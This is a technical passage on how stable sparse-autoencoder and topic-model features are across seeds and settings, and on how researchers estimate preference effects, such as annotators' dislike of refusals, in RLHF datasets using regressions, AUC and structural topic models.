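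Another possibility is that each run finds a stable core of real features and fills the remaining places with noise. Much of the evidence from GPT-2 supports this. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Removing them also did little damage to the autoencoder's reconstructions. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to make up for how rarely the unstable ones are active, and this still harmed the reconstructions much less than switching off the stable ones.

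But noise can't fully explain the instability, because the unstable features from each run together occupied a similar region of the model's activation space, even though the individual features didn't recur. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs describe this region in different coordinates.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose one run has the features "friendly" (direction u₁) and "formal" (u₂), at right angles to each other. Another run has "friendly and formal" (v₁) and "friendly but casual" (v₂), where

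v₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and v₂ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2

Any response pair with values f and g in the first run has the values (f + g)/√2 and (f − g)/√2 in the second. Both runs reconstruct the pair equally well, but the sparsity rule usually favours one description because it needs fewer active features. This is the first description if many responses are friendly without being formal, or formal without being friendly, and the second if friendliness nearly always comes with either marked formality or marked casualness. When the data contains a mixture of these cases, the result may depend on the starting point.

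The choice of coordinates changes what a researcher would say about preferences. If annotators reward friendliness by an amount β and don't care about formality, a regression on both features gives effects of β and 0 in the first run, and β/√2 for both features in the second. The two regressions make identical predictions, but a researcher using the second run would report that annotators like friendly formal responses and friendly casual ones, and might not notice that formality is irrelevant.

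To test whether this could happen in an autoencoder, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features, 80 pointing in unrelated directions and 20 lying in one plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, while the features in the plane had a reappearance rate of about 0.25. This shows that shared coordinates are enough to cause instability, but not that they cause most of it in real models. In GPT-2, the region that the unstable features occupied had an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions, so some overlap between runs would occur by chance.

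A developer can ignore a missing feature that was only noise, but one that has been split, merged or rotated may still describe something a model will learn. With a 32-feature model, a researcher can check for this by calculating how much of the squared length of the missing feature's direction can be rebuilt from the 32 directions in the rerun. If the share is 95%, the rerun contains the same information in another form. A random direction in WIMHF's 1,536-dimensional embedding space would score about 32/1,536, or 2%. Real response differences cluster in a few directions, so a fairer comparison would use the typical score of other patterns in the data. The check doesn't work on a whole autoencoder with thousands of features, because their directions can usually rebuild any direction.

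### Making features more stable

The most direct remedy is to combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features from many autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting autoencoder. It reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder, and its explanations scored slightly higher on average (0.85 versus 0.82). It did slightly worse on two tests of how precisely changing a few features alters what the model represents. Even pools of four or ten runs supplied enough stable features to fill most of the 16,384 places. Some features became less stable during the final training, so researchers should measure the reappearance rates again afterward.

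Hoyle and colleagues took a similar approach with topic models. They grouped matching topics from ten runs and averaged each group. The combined model agreed with human categories better than the median run in 97% of their comparisons, and it beat the best single run in about half. This is good evidence that the parts that recur across runs are closer to what people see in the texts. If the matching is loose, though, averaging could blend a tax topic and a financial crisis topic into a broad one that neither run contained.

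Researchers can also change the training so that fewer solutions are equally good. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights:

loss = reconstruction error + λ · (‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

W_enc and W_dec are the encoder and decoder weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Among features that remained in use, the share that met Paulo and Belrose's strict standard rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also eliminated around 90% of the features, and a similar loss would leave a 32-feature model with about three. In one comparison, 1,699 of 16,384 features remained, and a language model failed to produce a valid explanation for 115 of the 300 that the researchers sampled. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from having fewer features, in which case a smaller autoencoder might have done just as well.

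An older design, which penalizes feature activity instead of fixing the number of active features, had almost no features that consistently vanished on GPT-2. But at similar sparsity, it explained about 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the standard design.

Even a few reruns of a very large autoencoder take a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict which features are stable from a single run, using six statistics such as how often a feature is active. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their predictor ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction was to its ten nearest neighbours. Features in crowded regions reappeared more often, although Lim and colleagues had expected them to be less stable because a crowded region leaves more ways to choose directions.

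This shortcut is a poor fit for small models. In a 32-feature autoencoder, ten neighbours are nearly a third of the other features. The predictor also did worse than chance when Lim and colleagues moved it from Pythia to GPT-2 without rescaling the statistics, and moving it to embedding differences would be a bigger change. Small models take little enough compute that they can be rerun instead.

### A concept found in seven of nine reruns

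The big studies used model activations and thousands of features, so their rates may not hold for a 32-feature model of response differences. Such a model could be more stable, since Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between smaller autoencoders. WIMHF also trains its first eight features to work on their own, and Gerasimov and colleagues cite research in which a similar ordering improved consistency. But the model could also be less stable, because with only 32 features it has to merge ideas, and which ones it merges may depend on the seed. A preference dataset also provides far fewer examples than the billion or so tokens in the GPT-2 study. The only way to find out is to rerun the model on the dataset in question.

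With 1,536 inputs and 32 features, the encoder and decoder together have about 98,000 weights, so training takes little computing power once the embeddings exist. Labeling is the most demanding part of WIMHF, because testing five candidate labels for each of 32 features on 300 pairs takes 48,000 judgments. The reruns don't need labels, since the matching uses only directions and values.

Suppose a developer trains a model, labels one feature "refuses the user's request", and then retrains the model nine times with new seeds. The feature reappears in seven of the nine reruns, a rate of 0.78. If the runs are independent, the number of reappearances follows a binomial distribution, like heads in nine tosses of a biased coin. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 0.40 to 0.97. At a true rate of 0.40, seven or more reappearances would happen 2.5% of the time, and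 at 0.97, seven or fewer would be about as rare.

This interval is too wide to distinguish a feature that usually appears from one that appears less than half the time. Even nine reappearances in nine reruns would give a lower limit of only 0.66. To show that a feature's rate is at least 0.95, the standard Gerasimov and colleagues use for a stable feature, the developer would need 72 reappearances in a row. Fifty reruns would reduce the margin of error around 0.78 to about 11 percentage points, which is enough for most purposes and feasible for a model this small.

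The developer should also look at the two reruns without a match. In one, the best candidate might have a similarity of 0.68, just short of a match, and have failed mostly because of where the threshold was set. In the other, flat refusals and partial refusals might have separate features, each too different from the original to count as a match. The concept is then more robust than 0.78 suggests, but "refusal" might be two concepts.

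How strict the test is also depends on what the new seed controls. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues kept the order of the data fixed, which probably makes features easier to match. A developer who wants a stricter test can also shuffle the response pairs.

Finally, the developer repeats the regression on preference judgments in every rerun with a match. For example, the original run might show that refusals lower a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the seven reruns might give reductions of 30, 33, 28, 31, 12, 29 and 32 points. Six of these are within three points of the original. In the run with the 12-point reduction, the matched feature's similarity to the original is 0.72, which passes the threshold, but the feature is also active when a response helps and adds a warning. Annotators mind this broader behavior less than refusals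 alone.

The standard deviation of these seven estimates is about 7 points. If the standard error from the original run is 2 points, reporting only that error would make the effect look far more certain than it is. The effect has the same sign in every run, so the developer can be confident that annotators dislike refusals, but its size depends on how each run separates refusals from warnings.

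## Comparing results across methods and settings

Unlike rerunning an analysis with a new random seed, changing the number of features, the embedding model, the data cleaning or the discovery method produces a different analysis, often one that another researcher would have found just as reasonable. A concept that appears under only one of these choices may still be real, but readers need to know which choices it depends on.

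### Why there is no correct number of concepts

When an autoencoder has more features, one broad feature often becomes several narrower ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which a feature for base64 (a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters) became three features in a larger autoencoder, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text.

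Some researchers had hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find a canonical set of features, a unique and complete list in which no feature breaks down into simpler ones. Leask and colleagues tested this mainly on eight autoencoders for GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They copied individual features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measured whether the smaller one then reconstructed the model's activations better. Features with no close match in the smaller autoencoder usually helped, so the smaller one had been missing information. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

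Larger autoencoders have a different problem, because they can combine separate concepts into a single feature. Suppose the data contains three shapes in three colours. An autoencoder with six features, one per shape and one per colour, needs two active features to describe a blue square. An autoencoder with nine features can have one for each combination, so it needs only one active feature. Sparsity favours the nine-feature solution, even though it has no feature for "blue".

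To look for such compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a first, which had 49,152 features. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. The parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the breakdown is far from complete, but it is still hard to reconcile with a canonical list of features. The researchers recommend trying autoencoders of several sizes and choosing one that suits the task.

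In preference data, splitting changes the reported effects. Suppose a 32-feature model has one feature for refusals, active in 1,600 pairs. A 128-feature model splits it into 1,200 flat refusals, which lower a response's chance of winning by 40 points, and 400 refusals that suggest an alternative, which raise it by 10. The single feature would show an effect of about

0.75 × (−40) + 0.25 × 10 = −27.5 points

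Both models are right. A developer predicting how often the trained model will refuse may need only the average, but one deciding which pairs to relabel needs the split.

The split makes effects harder to detect, though. With n active pairs, the standard error of a change in win rate is roughly 1/√n, or 2.5 points for 1,600 pairs and 5 points for 400. Testing more features also raises the Bonferroni threshold, from about 3.16 standard errors for 32 features to 3.55 for 128. The smallest effect that passes therefore rises from about 8 points to about 18, so the test would miss the 10-point gain for refusals that offer an alternative.

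Movva and colleagues suggest using more features when the prompts and responses in a dataset are more varied, and more active features per pair when the responses are very long. Their criteria of low redundancy and many passing labels should give a readable list, but they favour whichever size produces the features that are easiest for a language model to describe. Paulo and Belrose found that larger sets of features also tend to be less stable across seeds.

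### Cleaning the data and choosing an embedding

Before fitting a topic model, researchers decide whether to ignore capital letters, strip word endings, count two-word phrases, and remove punctuation, numbers, common words or rare words. These seven yes-or-no choices give 2⁷ = 128 possible versions of the same collection. Denny and Spirling (2018), in *Text Preprocessing For Unsupervised Learning*, showed that such choices can greatly change the results of real models. They argue that theory is usually too vague to guide the choices, and that advice from supervised learning doesn't necessarily apply. Their software estimates how sensitive the results for a particular dataset are likely to be to these choices.

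Embedding models take raw text as input, so researchers no longer face most of these decisions, but they still have to decide which pairs to keep. For Reddit, Movva and colleagues keep a pair only if the preferred comment has at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. For PRISM, they use only the top-ranked and bottom-ranked responses when predicting judgments. Both rules remove pairs where the preference was close, so the associations probably look stronger than they would in the full data.

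Wedgwood and colleagues keep only the first turn of each conversation. One of the LMArena prompts that most strongly activates WIMHF's refusal feature begins "one last time but be more clear", so it is presumably a follow-up that this rule would remove. If users tend to work up to dangerous requests over several turns, an analysis of first turns will miss many of the refusals that matter most.

Both teams used the same OpenAI embedding model, so their agreement is no evidence that a different model would yield the same concepts. An analyst can test this by embedding the responses again with another developer's model and repeating the discovery step.

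### Five methods on the same pairs

Wedgwood and colleagues compared five discovery methods on 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM. Three language models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) supplied the preference judgments. Each method produced 32 features. The researchers counted how many labels passed and measured how well the 32 features together predicted the judgments.

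Their measure of prediction was AUC, short for "area under the curve". Take one pair that response A won and one that response B won. AUC is the probability that the predictor gives A a higher chance of winning in the pair that A did win:

AUC = Pr(p̂ᵢ > p̂ⱼ | yᵢ = 1, yⱼ = 0)

Here p̂ is the predicted chance that A wins, y is the actual judgment, and a tie counts as half. If the predictions are 0.8 and 0.4 for two pairs that A won, and 0.6 and 0.3 for two that B won, the pair that A won has the higher prediction in three of the four comparisons. The AUC is therefore 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

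| Method | Source of the 32 features | Passing labels | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | The directions in which response differences vary most | 4 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Trained on the response differences | 18 | 0.61–0.66 |
| Larger autoencoder, then selection | The 32 of 128 features that best predict the judgments | 7–17 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Supervised principal components | A layer of a neural network trained to predict the judgments | 0–4 | 0.81–0.84 |
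| Supervised sparse autoencoder | The same layer | 4–6 | 0.81–0.84 |

Principal components give every pair a value on every feature, so each feature tends to mix many differences. The autoencoder produced 14 more passing labels than principal components did, and its AUC was at most 0.02 lower, which makes it a good choice for anyone who wants to read the results. Selecting the most predictive features from a larger autoencoder recovered that 0.02 but lost between 1 and 11 of the labels. The ranges cover the three language models.

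The supervised methods predicted the judgments far better than the unsupervised ones, and Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that the relation between embedding differences and judgments is strongly nonlinear. They may be right, but their neural network also received the prompt's embedding, which the unsupervised methods did not, so some of the improvement could come from checking whether a response suits the request. Training the same network without the prompt's embedding would show how much of the improvement depends on it.

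Few of the supervised features got passing labels, but the rest may still capture real combinations of properties that have no short description. A developer could use a supervised model to predict judgments and an autoencoder to suggest concepts, as long as nobody presents the autoencoder's concepts as the reasons for the supervised model's predictions.

A method that learns no features can also do well. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, gave a language model a searchable database of activations and the texts they came from. For each new activation, the model retrieves similar examples, proposes a concept, subtracts that concept's direction and searches again. On bill summaries and Wikipedia passages, this method covered more of the concepts that human annotators had listed than a large, general-purpose sparse autoencoder did. It did badly on the bills at first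 because the database held few legal documents. Adding a small set of them fixed this, which shows that a missing concept may reflect missing reference texts. The experiment tested descriptions of single passages, and its autoencoder, unlike WIMHF's, had not been trained on the collections being described, so it doesn't show which method would work better on preference data.

### Two sets of concepts in one regression

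Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI, which asks a language model to propose principles. They took the top ten concepts from each method on each of five datasets, 50 per method. In separate regressions that controlled for length, 43 of WIMHF's concepts and 28 of the principles significantly predicted the preference judgments. In joint regressions with both sets, 34 of WIMHF's concepts and 21 of the principles did.

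A joint regression estimates each concept's association with the judgments while holding all the others constant:

Pr(y = 1) = σ(α + Σⱼ βⱼzⱼ + Σₖ δₖaₖ + γℓ_Δ)

where the z values belong to WIMHF's features, the a values to the principles, and ℓ_Δ is again the difference in length. If a feature and a principle both track refusals, the regression has trouble dividing the credit between them. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of each coefficient is 1/√(1 − 0.9²), or about 2.3, times what it would be without the overlap. Both might lose significance, even though each measures refusals well.

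The drops from 43 to 34 and from 28 to 21 are therefore a sign of some overlap. Since most of the significant concepts remained significant, each method also found something that the other's top ten did not cover. For example, none of the principles for LMArena mentioned unsafe responses or Markdown formatting. The overall pattern was reversed on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where eight principles remained significant in the joint regression but only four of WIMHF's concepts did.

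These results don't show which method's concepts are correct. WIMHF's values come from its autoencoder, so the regression would give the same result even if every label were wrong. A language model assigns the principles' values by reading the text and applying each principle as worded, so both the wording and the model's mistakes affect the result. Random mistakes usually weaken an association, which puts the principles at a disadvantage. A fairer comparison would have the same LLM judge apply both sets of labels to the same pairs.

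### What a high AUC is evidence for

Human judgments are noisy, so even a perfect predictor of them would not reach an AUC of 1. To estimate a realistic ceiling, Movva and colleagues trained a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B. Its AUC averaged 0.766 across five datasets, compared with 0.672 for WIMHF's features, so the features achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. A version with 8 billion parameters did about as well, although a much stronger model might raise the ceiling.

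The results behind this average vary widely by dataset. On LMArena, the features reached 0.700 and the reward model 0.716. On HH-RLHF, the features reached only 0.587 while the reward model reached 0.789, so the features captured 30% of the reward model's gain. A list of WIMHF concepts for HH-RLHF therefore leaves out much of what predicts the judgments.

More features probably wouldn't help much. A linear model with all 1,536 embedding differences reached 0.647 on HH-RLHF, so about 70% of the shortfall existed before the autoencoder reduced them to 32 numbers. The missing information may not be in the embeddings, or a linear model may be unable to use it.

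AUC is useful for measuring how much a whole set of concepts leaves out, but much less useful for judging one concept. The calculation never uses the label, so giving the concept "refuses the request" an unrelated label would leave the AUC unchanged. The label "emphasises sustainability" describes the rejected responses, but annotators apparently disliked them for giving irrelevant advice, which the label doesn't mention.

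A concept can also describe a real difference between responses but barely predict which response annotators prefer. In Community Alignment, responses differ in whether they discuss food, but a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature "does not discuss food, cuisine, or cooking-related experiences" multiplies the odds of winning by only about 1.02. Annotators on the whole seem to have little preference either way.

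Rare concepts barely register in the AUC even if they decide every pair in which they appear. Suppose one response mentions goblins in 0.5% of pairs and always wins. If a concept appears in a share f of pairs and predicts those perfectly, with no information about the rest, then

AUC = 0.5 + f − f²/2

which is 0.505 for the goblins. An analyst who ranked concepts by their contribution to AUC would put this one near the bottom, although training could turn it into a very noticeable habit.

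### Building a sensitivity table

A sensitivity table records what happens to each headline concept when the analyst changes one setting at a time. The procedure below is a proposal, not an established standard.

1. Choose the headline concepts and the alternative settings, and write down what will count as survival before running anything. Reasonable alternatives include half and four times as many features, a second embedding model, a different rule for keeping pairs and a different discovery method.
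2. Run each setting with several seeds. Otherwise a concept that vanished by bad luck will look like one that depends on the setting.
3. Match concepts by correlating their values on pairs that both analyses include, ignoring the sign. Directions from different embedding models aren't comparable, so cosine similarity won't work here. To set the threshold, check how strongly unrelated concepts correlate.
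4. If no single feature matches, try to predict the original values from the two or three closest features, using new pairs to check the prediction. Success suggests a split. If one new feature matches two of the original concepts, they have merged.
5. Record the effect on preference judgments in every setting. For instruction data, record how often the concept appears.

Here is an invented table for a dataset of chatbot conversations. The numbers are changes in win rate, in percentage points.

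| Setting | Refuses the request | Uses headings and lists | Sounds cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 32 features | −31 | +19 | −8 |
| 16 features | Survives, −29 | Survives, +18 | Merges with refusals |
| 128 features | Splits, −38 and −12 | Survives, +19 | Survives, −7 |
| Second embedding model | Survives, −30 | Missing | Survives, −9 |
| First turns only | Survives, −22 | Survives, +20 | Missing |
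| Inverse Constitutional AI | Survives, −27 | Missing | Missing |

Refusals appear in some form in every row and always lower the chance of winning, so the developer can report this with confidence. The size of the effect depends on which responses count as refusals and which turns are in the data. Three of the alternatives use the original embedding model, so the five rows are not fully independent confirmations.

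The formatting concept is missing from two rows, but this is weak evidence against it. A short program can count headings and bullet points in every response. If the counts predict the judgments, the pattern is in the data, and the second embedding model probably represents formatting poorly.

The cautious tone is harder to interpret. It may occur mostly in later turns, after a user has pushed the chatbot towards something risky, or the smaller first-turn dataset may have too few examples for the autoencoder to give it a feature. The developer can test this by running the method on a random sample of full conversations the same size as the first-turn dataset. If the concept reappears, the later turns matter; if not, the likelier explanation is a lack of data.

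## Estimating how concepts vary with preferences, annotators and datasets

A concept that is stable across all seeds and settings can still mislead a developer about the people who judged the data. Developers usually report a covariate effect, such as a concept's association with the preference judgment, the annotator's country or the source dataset. Social scientists estimate such effects with the structural topic model, which has been defended against the criticism that it assumes the effects it is meant to find.

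### The structural topic model

An ordinary topic model uses only a document's words, even when the researcher knows who wrote it and when. *A Model of Text for Experimentation in the Social Sciences* (Roberts, Stewart and Airoldi, 2016) presents a model in which this information can affect how much a document discusses each topic and which words it uses for that topic.

For the amount of discussion, the model gives each document d a score for every topic and turns the scores into shares:

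η_d ~ Normal(X_d · γ, Ω)

θ(d, k) = exp(η(d, k)) / Σⱼ exp(η(d, j))

X_d holds the document's variables, such as its date or its author's party, and γ holds their coefficients. Ω allows documents with the same variables to have different topic scores, and some topics to tend to appear together. The last topic's score is always 0. Statisticians call this a logistic-normal regression.

Suppose a model has topics for the courts, farming and everything else, and a typical senator's press release has scores of −2, −1 and 0 on them, respectively. The courts topic has a share of 9%. If chairing the Judiciary Committee adds 1 to the courts score, that share rises to 21%. Farming's share falls from 24% to 21% because the shares must add up to 1, even though the senator's interest in farming hasn't changed.

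A second equation covers the choice of words. The probability of word v in topic k, for a document from source s, is proportional to

exp(m(v) + κ(k, v) + κ(s, v) + κ(s, k, v))

Here m(v) is the logarithm of how common the word is overall. The other terms adjust it for the topic, the source, and the way this source discusses this topic. Adding logarithms multiplies rates, so a word might be 50 times as common in a topic as elsewhere, and twice as common again when one source discusses that topic. *stm*, Roberts, Stewart and Tingley's (2019) guide to their software, describes a model of American political blogs from 2008. In that model, liberal blogs discussing Guantánamo leaned towards "torture", and conservative blogs towards "illegal" and "law". Without this equation, a model might create a separate Guantánamo topic for each side, making it look as if the two sides discussed different subjects.

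### Estimating an effect and its uncertainty

The fitting procedure alternates between estimating each document's topic shares and re-estimating the coefficients from those shares. A document's variables therefore influence its estimated shares. If a short press release could be about either courts or policing, the model will estimate a larger share for courts when the author chairs the Judiciary Committee. Both equations also shrink their coefficients towards zero unless the data provide good evidence of an effect.

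The shares are estimates, so a regression that treats them as exact will understate its uncertainty. The usual remedy, called the method of composition, draws a plausible set of shares for every document, runs the regression on them, and then draws plausible coefficients from within the regression's own margin of error. It repeats this many times and pools the results. *Estimation of the Structural Topic Model*, the software's manual by Roberts, Stewart and Tingley, advises including every variable from the regression in the topic model too. If a variable is left out, the drawn shares ignore it, which will tend to shrink its estimated effect.

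Roberts, Stewart and Airoldi tested the structural topic model on 50 artificial datasets of 100 documents each, in which a topic's share rose and fell in a wave as another variable increased. The model recovered the wave in nearly every dataset, while an ordinary topic model produced curves that varied widely. In a larger test with 100 topics, the 95% intervals for documents' topic shares contained the true share close to 95% of the time when that share was below 5% or above 15%. The structural topic model generated the artificial texts, so it could perform worse on real language. The intervals are also based on a single run and don't account for any change in the topics between random seeds.

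An association that everyone expects can help validate a topic. Grimmer found that senators write more about the business of committees they chair, which is evidence that his topics measure what their names suggest. In the blog model, a topic about Sarah Palin peaks at the end of August 2008, when she became John McCain's running mate. The expected association has to be specific, though, because a topic about the party conventions would have peaked at about the same time. The check is also weaker if the model used the variable to estimate the topics.

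### Does the model bake in the effect?

Critics can use that last point to object to the whole approach. If the model uses a variable to infer what documents are about, it may create some of the association it then reports between that variable and the documents' content. The software guide describes this worry as "baking in" the conclusion.

Roberts, Stewart, Tingley and colleagues (2014), in *Structural Topic Models for Open Ended Survey Responses*, use a permutation test to check whether the model manufactures effects. Their data came from a survey experiment in which some people wrote about what worried them about immigration and others about what they thought of it. The researchers shuffled the record of who had received which question, refitted the entire topic model, and noted the largest effect on any topic, repeating this 100 times. If the model manufactured effects, they would appear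 in the shuffled data too.

Most of the shuffled effects were close to zero, and the real one was far larger than any of them. If the question had no influence on the answers, the chance of a result that extreme would be about 1 in 101. More than 5% of the shuffled runs had an interval that excluded zero, which is expected when the researchers pick the largest of several effects each time. Comparing the real effect with the largest shuffled effects accounts for this selection.

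Human coding provides independent support. One research assistant classed 74% of the "worried" answers as negative towards immigrants, compared with 39% of the others. A second classed 86% of the "worried" answers and 60% of the others as negative.

The permutation test is a good answer to the charge of baking in, but it shows only that an association exists in the data. In this case the questions were assigned at random, so the question was probably the cause. Annotators are not randomly assigned to countries, so a shuffled-country test could rule out an artefact of the model and still leave open whether annotators differ in their tastes or only in the prompts they write.

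### Predicting judgments from concepts

The structural topic model treats the concept as the outcome and predicts it from variables such as party. This suits instruction data, where a developer might ask how much more often one source dataset's answers flatter the user than another's. With preference data, the usual question is how the concept predicts the preference judgment, which makes the judgment the outcome.

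WIMHF, the method from Movva and colleagues, learns its features without using the preference judgments, so it can't fit the features to them. Methods that use the judgments to form concepts, including Inverse Constitutional AI and the supervised methods that Wedgwood and colleagues compared, are more likely to produce concepts that match the judgments by chance. A developer can test these methods by swapping the winner and loser in a random half of the pairs and rerunning the whole method, including the step that proposes concepts. Any effects that appear are the size to expect by chance.

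To express an effect as a change in win rate, Movva and colleagues first drop every pair in which the feature is zero. They then fit

Pr(y = 1) = σ(α + β · D + γ · ℓ_Δ)

where D is 1 if response A shows more of the concept and 0 if response B does, and ℓ_Δ is the difference in word count. The change in win rate is the average, over these pairs, of

σ(α + β + γ · ℓ_Δ) − σ(α + γ · ℓ_Δ)

The 31-point penalty for refusals on LMArena is the difference between a response's chance of winning when it refuses more than the other response and its chance when it refuses less. For responses of equal length, those chances are roughly 34.5% and 65.5%. The penalty doesn't mean that refusing lowers a response's chance of winning from 50% to 19%.

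The figure also applies only to pairs in which the feature is active. In LMArena, refusals have the largest effect but appear in only 16% of pairs. Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, raises the win rate by 19 points and appears in 45% of pairs. Multiplying each effect by its frequency gives about 5 for refusals and 8.6 for formatting, so formatting may well have more influence on the dataset as a whole.

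Controlling for length is sensible because annotators in many datasets prefer longer answers, but it changes what the regression estimates. With the control, the regression compares a refusal with an equally short attempt to help, so the estimated penalty for refusing excludes the penalty that refusals usually incur for being short. Training rewards the whole response, including its length, so a developer who wants to predict a model's behaviour should look at the estimates with and without the control. The control also assumes that 100 extra words have the same effect on the log-odds whether the other response has 50 words or 1,000. Repeating the analysis on pairs of similar length is an easy way to check whether this assumption affects the results.

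Some results match earlier studies, which found that annotators reward relevance and formatting. On Community Alignment, direct and practical answers gain 36 points, and prose in place of lists loses 48. Like the committee chairs, these familiar results make the less familiar ones more believable.

### Opposite preferences in different datasets

LMArena users vote against refusals, but HH-RLHF annotators tend to favour them for violent or illegal requests, where engaging instead of refusing lowers a response's win rate by 14 points. In PKU-SafeRLHF, fulfilling a harmful request lowers the win rate by 34 points. In the Tulu 3 mixture, which many developers use for training, fulfilling requests that break content guidelines raises it by 10 points. A developer who combines such datasets may be rewarding and punishing the same behaviour.

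The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because each dataset has its own autoencoder. LMArena's feature covers refusals of any request, and HH-RLHF's covers compliance with dangerous requests, so someone could consistently dislike both.

To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues wrote 12 fixed descriptions and had an LLM judge apply them to 10,000 random pairs from each dataset. Several preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it on HH-RLHF. An informal tone helps on LMArena but has the largest negative effect of the 12 on PRISM. Emphasising harms and negative consequences helps on Reddit but hurts on Community Alignment. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of separate features, provided the judge is about equally accurate on every dataset. None of the 12 descriptions is a plain refusal, so the best-known contrast, over refusals,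 still depends on features with different meanings.

Even a clean contrast between datasets can have several explanations. LMArena and HH-RLHF differ in their annotators, their prompts and the models that wrote the responses, and any of these differences could produce the reversal.

### Annotators who go against the trend

Averages can also hide disagreement within a dataset. Community Alignment records which annotator made each judgment, so Movva and colleagues could let the effect of a concept vary from person to person:

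Pr(y = 1) = σ(α + β(j, a) · z_j + γ · ℓ_Δ), with β(j, a) ~ Normal(β_j, τ_j²)

Here β(j, a) is the effect of feature j for annotator a, β_j is the average effect, and τ_j is the spread of effects across annotators. The researchers fitted a regression for each annotator and then pooled the results, allowing for the noise in each estimate.

Annotators disagree by far the most about using prose instead of lists. This feature's average effect is −0.37, the most negative in the dataset, but its spread is 0.42. An annotator who prefers prose is at least 0.37/0.42 = 0.88 standard deviations above the average, and about 19% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. Movva and colleagues report 18%, presumably from unrounded figures.

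This share comes from a fitted bell curve. Counting the annotators whose estimated effects are above zero would probably give too high a share. If each estimate had a standard error of 0.3, the estimates would have a spread of √(0.42² + 0.3²) = 0.52, and 24% of them would be above zero.

The disagreement seems real. When the researchers split the annotators in half and estimated each feature's spread in each half, the two sets of estimates had a rank correlation of 0.77. Learning a person's taste for prose from 16 of their conversations also improved predictions of their other judgments, but only by about 1%. It is less clear that the disagreement is about style, because annotators write their own prompts, and someone who asks for stories has more reason to want prose than someone who asks for packing lists.

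The share of annotators who disagree with the average preference is hard to interpret without the size of the effect. For example, the feature for not discussing food has an average effect of 0.02 and a spread of 0.07, so about 39% of annotators have the opposite preference, but nearly all of them hold it weakly.

For demographic differences, Movva and colleagues fit one regression with a single effect and another in which each group has its own. They test whether the second fits better with the statistic

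2 · (log L₂ − log L₁)

where L₁ and L₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to the observed judgments. After correction for the number of features, the taste for prose varies significantly with age, education and gender. The effect of cultural or spiritual reflections varies with education and politics.

These results need some caution because the test treats every judgment as independent. One person may contribute hundreds of judgments, so a few prolific annotators with unusual tastes could make their whole group look different. A permutation test can account for this if it shuffles ages or countries among annotators, keeping each person's judgments together. Shuffling individual judgments would spread each person's judgments across groups and make almost any group difference look significant.

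### What the sustainability coefficient measures

In Community Alignment, the 34-point penalty for emphasising sustainability seems to reflect annotators' dislike of irrelevant advice more than dislike of environmentalism. Movva and colleagues based that interpretation on the annotators' politics and a few examples, so it needs a proper test.

This explanation is plausible because the model that wrote the responses was instructed to vary their values, so one of the four answers might adopt an environmental outlook whether or not the prompt called for it. Other outlooks do badly too. Responses gain 20 points by not emphasising community ties and 19 by not emphasising technology, and they lose 25 by offering cultural or spiritual reflections. Annotators seem to have wanted an answer to their question and to have marked down content that distracted from it.

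Annotators' attitudes may still play some part. The effect of sustainability varies significantly with their politics and country, which irrelevance alone wouldn't obviously explain. Irrelevance is also a poor explanation for one of the published examples, where the user asks what is driving the growth of remote work and the losing response names environmental concerns, which is at least an attempt to answer.

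This is a case of confounding: emphasis on sustainability goes along with something else, irrelevance to the prompt, that affects the judgment. An invented breakdown shows how much an average could hide:

| Prompts | Share of pairs | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability is relevant | 10% | +20 |
| Sustainability is not relevant | 90% | −40 |
| All | 100% | −34 |

These annotators like sustainability when it matters to the question, yet the overall figure is exactly the one for Community Alignment.

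The natural remedy is to condition on the type of prompt. Simply adding prompt type to the regression as another control won't work. Both responses answer the same prompt, and Movva and colleagues decide at random which one to call A, so the prompt can't predict whether A wins. Prompt type has to change the effect of the concept:

Pr(y = 1) = σ(α + β · z + δ · t · z + γ · ℓ_Δ)

where z is the sustainability feature and t is 1 if sustainability is relevant to the prompt and 0 if it isn't. The effect is β for irrelevant prompts and β + δ for relevant ones. People or an LLM judge should decide on t from the prompt alone, since seeing the responses might influence them. If irrelevance explains the penalty, it should shrink or reverse where t is 1. If annotators dislike environmentalism, it should remain.

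Movva and colleagues inferred irrelevance from reading examples and did not run this test. The test wouldn't need much data, because 400 suitable pairs would give a margin of error of about 10 points, small enough to distinguish −34 from zero.

Finding those pairs could be harder. When a user asks about cutting emissions, all the responses will probably discuss the environment, so the feature will often be close to zero. The dataset may contain few pairs in which sustainability is relevant and only one response emphasises it. In that case the developer can't answer the question with any regression, and has to collect new responses that differ in how much they emphasise sustainability.

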